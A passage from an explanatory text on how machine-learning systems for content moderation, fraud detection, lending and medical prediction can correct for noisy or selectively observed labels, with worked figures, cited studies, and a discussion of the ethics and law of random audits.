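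Xiaohongshu's library looks up its stored labels for every new case, so correcting a label takes effect at once. A trained model is harder to correct because training adjusts millions of internal numbers in response to all the labels together, and engineers can't simply remove one label's effect. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the mistaken label.

Retraining takes less compute if engineers split the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. One bad label then affects only one model, and engineers retrain only that one. Most of the saving disappears if the bad labels are scattered, since 50 of them placed at random would hit about 18 of the 20 parts. Keeping all the labels that came from one judgment in the same part helps prevent this. Other methods adjust the existing model to approximate what it would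 have been without the label, but it is harder to verify that they worked.

The old model may also have labelled data for its successor, and deleting the original mistakes leaves those labels in place. The source field should name the model version, so staff can find that version's labels and recheck a sample.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A platform usually doesn't know which of its labels are wrong, but it may know roughly how many. Suppose reviewers flag 2% of innocent posts, miss 30% of violating ones, and flag 5% of all posts. If π is the share of posts that truly violate, then:

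0.05 = 0.70π + 0.02(1 − π)

This gives π = 0.03 / 0.68, or about 4.4%. The probability that a flagged post violates is therefore:

0.70 × 0.044 / 0.05 ≈ 0.62

For 100,000 posts, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 3,088 | 1,324 | 4,412 |
| Innocent | 1,912 | 93,676 | 95,588 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Ordinary training treats all 5,000 flagged posts as certain violations. A *soft label* instead gives the probability that a post is a violation, here 0.62 for a flagged post and 0.014 for an unflagged one. The model can then fit its training data without predicting that every flagged post is certain to be a violation.

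Using 0.62 for every flag is crude, because some flagged posts look much worse than others. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, analyse a better method called forward correction. The model estimates the chance *p* that a post violates, and the training software converts this into the chance that a reviewer would have flagged the post. It then compares the result with what the reviewer did. In effect, each flagged post gets its own soft label:

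0.70*p* / (0.70*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

A flag raises a 1% estimate to 26%, a 10% estimate to 80%, and a 50% estimate to 97%. In theory, with unlimited data and the right error rates, forward correction leads to the same decisions as training on correct labels.

### Where the error rates come from

The answer depends heavily on the rate of false flags, because nearly all posts are innocent:

| Innocent posts flagged | Posts that truly violate | Flags that are right |
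|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 81% |
| 2% | 4.4% | 62% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 42% |

The miss rate has much less effect on the share of flags that are right. If reviewers missed 50% of violations instead of 30%, about 62% of flags would still be right, although the share of posts that violate the rules would rise to 6.3%.

The most reliable way to estimate these rates is to have specialists recheck a random sample without seeing the original labels. Rechecking 400 flags would give the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points.

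Without a recheck, engineers often look for *anchor points*, cases that certainly belong to one category. If a kind of post always breaks the rule and reviewers flag it 70% of the time, they miss 30%. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) explains that the usual method is fragile because it uses the case with the highest predicted chance of a flag as its anchor, so one bad prediction can spoil the estimate. If the model predicts a 90% chance when the true chance is 70%, the estimated miss rate is 10% instead of 30%.

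The labels alone can't show how often reviewers make mistakes, even if reviewers have one fixed error rate on violating posts and another on innocent ones. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that different error rates can fit the same data. Suppose reviewers flag 2% of the most harmless-looking posts and 70% of the worst-looking ones. They may be wrongly flagging 2% of innocent posts and missing 30% of violating ones, or they may be right every time, in which case 30% of the worst-looking posts are innocent.

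### When mistakes depend on the case

The calculation also assumes that every innocent post has the same 2% chance of a false flag. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 posts show historical propaganda, and only 20 of them break the rule. Reviewers who overlook captions flag 14 of those 20, but they also flag 392 (40%) of the 980 innocent posts, so only about 3% of their flags on historical posts are right.

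The formula gives a badly wrong answer for these posts. It assumes that reviewers flag only 2% of innocent posts, so it attributes the high flag rate to violations. It estimates that 57% of historical posts break the rule, when only 2% do, and that 98% of flags are right. The teacher would have done better with the crude soft label of 0.62.

A separate error rate for historical posts would solve this, but someone has to suspect that those posts are a problem and recheck some of them. Researchers have also tried to learn such differences from the data. *MIND* (2026) assumes that mistakes come from a limited number of types and that some cases clearly belong to each type. Without a constraint like this, the data can't determine error rates that vary from case to case.

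Knowing the error rates exactly may not stop a model from learning wrong labels. Feng and colleagues corrupted the labels in two standard image collections, then trained a network using forward correction with the true error rates. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell until the corrected model was no better than an uncorrected one. Because each image had only one label, the network eventually memorised the labels, including the wrong ones.

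In one version of their method, Feng and colleagues started with a network that had already learned general visual features, trained only its last layer, and blended images during training. This raised accuracy from 43% to 83% on one collection whose labels they had scrambled at a rate of 90%. But on clothing photographs with real labelling mistakes, this version reached only 62%, compared with 69% for ordinary training and 72% for a version that trained the whole network.

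The other change was to collect more labels for each image. Accuracy improved steadily as the number rose from one to ten. For a platform, this would mean collecting ten judgments made separately, without counting copies of an earlier one.

### Finding individual wrong labels

Engineers can use *confident learning* to look for mislabelled posts. They train a model on part of the data and use it to predict labels for the rest, so that no prediction depends on the post's own label. They then calculate the model's average confidence in each category. Suppose it gives posts labelled "allowed" an average 90% chance of being allowed. If it gives a post labelled "violation" a 95% chance of being allowed, that label is worth reviewing because the prediction is above the 90% average.

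Predicting posts outside the training data is important because a model can learn to reproduce the wrong labels it was trained on. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that after 40 passes through their training data, image models' predictions differed from at most 1.9% of the labels, although between 8% and 58% of the labels were wrong. Stopping training early can instead make too many labels look wrong. After two passes, the paper's method estimated that about 53% of the labels in a collection of food photographs were wrong, when the actual share was 40%, because the model had not yet learned some of the correct labels.

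*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compares detection methods by how many wrong labels remain after a fixed amount of rechecking. If the platform can recheck 1,000 of its 5,000 flags, a perfect method would leave 912 of the 1,912 wrong ones, while choosing at random would leave about 1,530.

Confident learning would probably miss the poster. A model that has learned how often reviewers flag historical propaganda would give such a post only about a 59% chance of being allowed, below the 90% needed to raise suspicion. Re-deciding stored cases with a similar model has the same weakness.

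### When the lack of a finding is not a clearance

*Positive-unlabelled learning* treats confirmed violations as violations and every other case as unknown. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied it to firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market, where auditors had confirmed fraud at a few. The rest might be honest, might never have been audited, or might have hidden their fraud from an auditor.

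Suppose the model puts a firm's risk of fraud at 60%, and the authority misses one fraudulent firm in three. If the authority has found nothing, the firm still has a 33% chance of being fraudulent:

(⅓ × 0.60) / (1 − ⅔ × 0.60) ≈ 0.33

Conventional training would label the same firm honest.

The tax authority had already reinspected two of the six firms the model ranked highest and found both noncompliant. It chose the other four for inspection after seeing the results. In simulations with 400 firms, 15 of the 45 fraudulent firms had escaped detection. On average, the model placed 39% of these 15 among its top 15 suspects, compared with 25% for the best competing method.

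It was much worse at estimating how much fraud the authority had missed. Its average estimate of the miss rate was 19%, when the true rate was 33%, and it estimated about seven undetected firms instead of 15. Bourazas and colleagues show that a shared miss rate raises or lowers every firm's score by the same factor, so a wrong estimate needn't change the ranking. It does affect how many firms the authority thinks it should inspect.

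The courier company could have used this approach, treating deactivated couriers as thieves and the others as unknown. But the basic method assumes that every thief is equally likely to go undetected, while the company's risk engine tended to miss a particular kind of thief. The method also assumes that every confirmed case is correct, so it would not have helped people who were put on the Dutch fraud list because of an unproven tip.

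### What the labels leave out

All these corrections need some information about the cases being corrected. If investigators never look at a group, it has no labels to correct, and results from other groups can be misleading.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes a medical example in which researchers trained models to predict from heart tracings which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The labels existed only for patients whom doctors had selected for an invasive test. Among those patients, the models' AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the AUC for serious heart problems in the next 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

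The two groups had different outcome measures, but the researchers offer a convincing explanation for the reversal. Doctors tend to test a patient with a normal-looking tracing only when something else, such as symptoms, worries them. Among tested patients, a normal tracing can therefore look like a warning sign. A fraud office could create the same pattern by investigating normal-looking claims only after a reliable tip.

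In a simulation, weighting the tested patients by the information available to the model did not prevent the reversal, but adding the doctors' other reasons for testing to the weighting did. A label's provenance should therefore include the reason for the review as well as its result.

Sometimes an earlier decision permanently hides the outcome. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 people who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Doctors may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, and the patient's death then seems to confirm their prediction. For 1,429 patients, the withdrawal of life support or a fatal complication made it impossible to know whether they could have recovered. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery,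 and the researchers used the average as a soft label.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The last model therefore did worse than that on patients whose outcomes were known, although its AUC had not fallen. The extra weight that the second and third models gave to known bad outcomes caused part of the poor score.

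Agreement with the experts is also not the same as accuracy, because they may share the pessimism that led other doctors to withdraw treatment. Shen and colleagues sensibly report results for the two groups separately, so that readers don't mistake expert opinions for observed outcomes.

### Choosing investigations at random

An institution can investigate a case if the truth can still be established. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose that insurers choose claims to investigate at random, with each claim's probability of selection proportional to its suspected chance of fraud. A claim with a 60% chance of fraud would be twice as likely to be chosen as one with a 30% chance, and even the least suspicious claims would occasionally be fully investigated.

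Their simulation shows why always investigating the most suspicious claim can fail. Each claim had two characteristics, scored from 0 to 1, which were equally strong signs of fraud. The insurer initially believed that the first mattered twice as much as the second. It always investigated claims that scored 1 on both, about 88% of which were fraudulent.

From those claims alone, the insurer could learn the combined effect of the two characteristics but not the effect of each. For a claim with both characteristics, the model predicts 88% whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 1.5 and 0.5. But for a claim with only the first characteristic, the first pair of weights predicts 73% and the second pair 82%. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on the wrong values, whereas they settled on the right ones when the insurer selected claims at random in proportion to suspicion.

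The method assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth and that the insurer's formula has the right general form. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that the method always learns correctly, and they tested it only in simulations.

It also catches less fraud in the short term. Suppose an insurer receives ten claims a day and can investigate one. One claim has a 50% chance of being fraudulent and the others have a 5% chance each. Over 100 days, the expected results are:

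| How the insurer chooses | Frauds found | Honest customers investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most suspicious | 50 | 50 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 29 | 71 |
| Purely at random | 9 or 10 | 90 or 91 |
| Most suspicious on 90 days, purely at random on 10 | 46 | 54 |

The insurer would learn very little from ten random checks, so although the last option looks attractive here, it would have to continue for a long time. Whatever mix the insurer uses, it should record each claim's chance of selection. It can then weight the results to estimate how common fraud is overall, as the police could weight the crimes their patrols found.

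### When a lender changes its own applicants

*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose decisions change the people they make predictions about. If a lender rewards a long credit history, more people will try to build one. The lender then retrains its model on the new applicants, and applicants change their behaviour again in response. Under certain conditions, this process settles on a stable model, meaning one that best fits the population it produces.

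Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can go badly wrong if a lender learns only from the people it accepts. In their simplest example, every applicant would repay a loan. One in ten has a certain characteristic, and the lender starts with a slight preference for it. It accepts only those applicants, and they all repay. Retraining then raises the weight on the characteristic as far as the lender's settings allow, although the best weight would be zero if the lender had repayment data for everyone. The applicants never change, so the missing data on rejected applicants is enough to cause the failure.

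Reject inference typically fills in a guess for each refused applicant. Valdrighi and colleagues instead use a range of possible repayment rates and train the model for the worst case within it. If the lender knows nothing about refused applicants, the range is 0% to 100%. The lender can narrow the range by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two applicants. If accepted applicants with a certain profile repay 40% of the time, a refused applicant one unit away has a 25% to 55% chance of repaying.

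In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average range shrank to about eight percentage points. The lender lost about as much as one that could see every outcome, and its final model was closer to the stable one than was a model trained only on accepted applicants.

This result depends on knowing the limit on how quickly repayment chances can change from one applicant to another, which the lender can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In a separate experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this limit from a small group of applicants accepted at random. Their method may therefore reduce the number of risky test loans, but the lender would probably still need some.

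The mathematical guarantee also requires that applicants not react too strongly to each new model, and even then the method only stays within a certain distance of the stable model. A stable model can also be far from the best one. For example, a lender might settle into a pattern that keeps capable borrowers poor and then predict their poverty accurately.

### Abstention and the expiry of evidence

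A system can also abstain, leaving a case to a person when it is not sure enough. A platform might remove posts with at least a 95% chance of violating, keep those below 5%, and send the rest to reviewers. A post whose flag implies a 62% chance of violating would then go to a reviewer. But abstention depends on accurate probabilities. The faulty correction for historical propaganda gave flagged posts a 98% chance of violating, so the software would have removed them without human review.

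*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) bases the decision to automate on random audits rather than the model's confidence. Its framework lets software approve or block payments whose scores fall in a given range only if audits show that few of those decisions would be wrong. It calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, then adds an allowance for how much fraud may have changed since the audits. If the total is above the limit, people make the decisions.

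In one example, 6,643 audits of low-scoring online payments had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.91%, just within the 2% limit, so the software could approve such payments. But the audits were 15.2 days old on average. If the fraud rate might rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, their age would add 0.15 points, bringing the upper estimate to 2.06%, and the software could no longer approve those payments. In this framework, the allowance for age grows as audits get older, until the estimate exceeds the limit and they no longer justify approval.

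Someone has to choose that allowance. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about today's error rate if fraud can change without limit. In a stress test, the framework wrongly permitted automation up to 4% of the time with the right allowance, but up to 61% of the time when it was set too low, at half that size.

Deng tested the framework on three sets of past transactions, with simulated audits:

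| Transactions | Automated if fraud doesn't change | Share needing human work | Automated if the error rate may rise by 2.5% of its limit each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 84% | 24% | 5% |
| Bank cards | 67% | 46% | 5% |
| Bitcoin | 81% | 43% | 60% |

The first two columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated decisions. Period length differs between sets (for example, an hour for bank cards but a day for online payments), so readers can't use the last column to rank the sets.

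Only the Bitcoin dataset ever provided enough evidence for automatic blocking. In the other two, the software could approve payments by itself but not refuse them. A fraud team using this framework would therefore often need people to confirm refusals, the decisions most likely to harm innocent customers.

Auditing more sometimes reduced the amount of human work. For online payments, people handled 27% of cases when the team audited 5%, but 23% when it audited 10%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At an audit rate of 30%, the audits themselves raised that share to 38%.

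The framework failed one of its tests. Deng expected all automation of synthetic bank account applications to stop at the highest assumed rate of change, but 99% continued because the evidence was still strong enough after allowing for that change. A single warning level will therefore not suit every system.

Individual labels need expiry dates as well. A verdict made under an old version of a rule may be wrong under the new one, so staff should recheck it or leave it out of training. But deleting labels purely by age can strengthen a feedback loop, as it could in the police simulation. An institution that deletes old flags should replace them with labels from new random audits, or its remaining data will mostly reflect its latest suspicions.

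### Is it right to audit innocent people?

Randomly rechecking people whom a system has already flagged is easy to justify because they are already suffering the consequences and a second look may clear them. Checking people nobody suspects is harder to justify because most of them are innocent and each check reveals little. In the example with 100,000 posts, a full review of 1,000 unflagged ones would find about 14 violations, and the platform could conclude only that the true rate was probably between about 0.7% and 2.1%.

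This hardly matters for a public post, because a reviewer can read it without the author noticing. But a welfare recipient may have to hand over bank statements or let an investigator into her bedroom. She could fairly object that she has done nothing to deserve it and that the city mainly wants better statistics.

The best reply is that without random checks, Rotterdam would still have searched people's homes, but it would have known much less about whether its model chose people sensibly. Random selection also spreads the burden more evenly than a model that repeatedly selects young mothers. However, it does so only within the group being checked, so a random audit of welfare recipients still misses wealthy tax evaders.

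In Europe, the right to respect for private life and the home means that an authority needs a legal basis for such checks and must show that they are necessary and proportionate. The GDPR also requires the authority to have a specific purpose and to use no more personal data than that purpose requires. A city could argue that only a random sample can reveal whether its model overlooks or unfairly targets certain groups, but it would find it much harder to justify home visits if documents would answer the question. The fines for the Dutch fraud list show that an authority needs a legal basis even when its intentions are good.

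The law can also favour audits. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that a test using only observed outcomes can overstate accuracy, for example if the people a court refused to release would not have reoffended. However, a duty to be accurate does not by itself give an authority the power to investigate someone.

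Some questions can be answered without an audit. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that one can sometimes prove that another algorithm would be more accurate for two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. An authority should try such methods before it investigates people at random.

American courts have considered how officials choose whom to stop. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court barred police from stopping individual drivers at their own discretion to check licences. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), it allowed checkpoints where police stopped every driver to look for signs of drunkenness. A lottery that staff can't influence resembles a checkpoint more than a stop at an officer's discretion. The Court also ruled in *Wyman v. James* (1971) that New York could end a mother's welfare payments because she refused a home visit, though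 a constitutional search can still be unfair.

An authority can make random audits fairer by starting with the least intrusive check, limiting how often it can choose the same person, and never recording the audit itself as a reason for suspicion. It should also decide beforehand what to do with the results. Amsterdam's experts re-examined old applications without any consequences for the applicants. Ignoring a large fraud would be hard to defend, but an authority could let people correct small mistakes without a penalty if only a random audit revealed them.

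Random leniency raises different problems, such as test loans that can leave borrowers in debt. A platform should not republish a random sample of posts removed as threats of violence to see whether anyone gets hurt. It can instead send the posts to independent reviewers and keep them offline until the reviewers decide.
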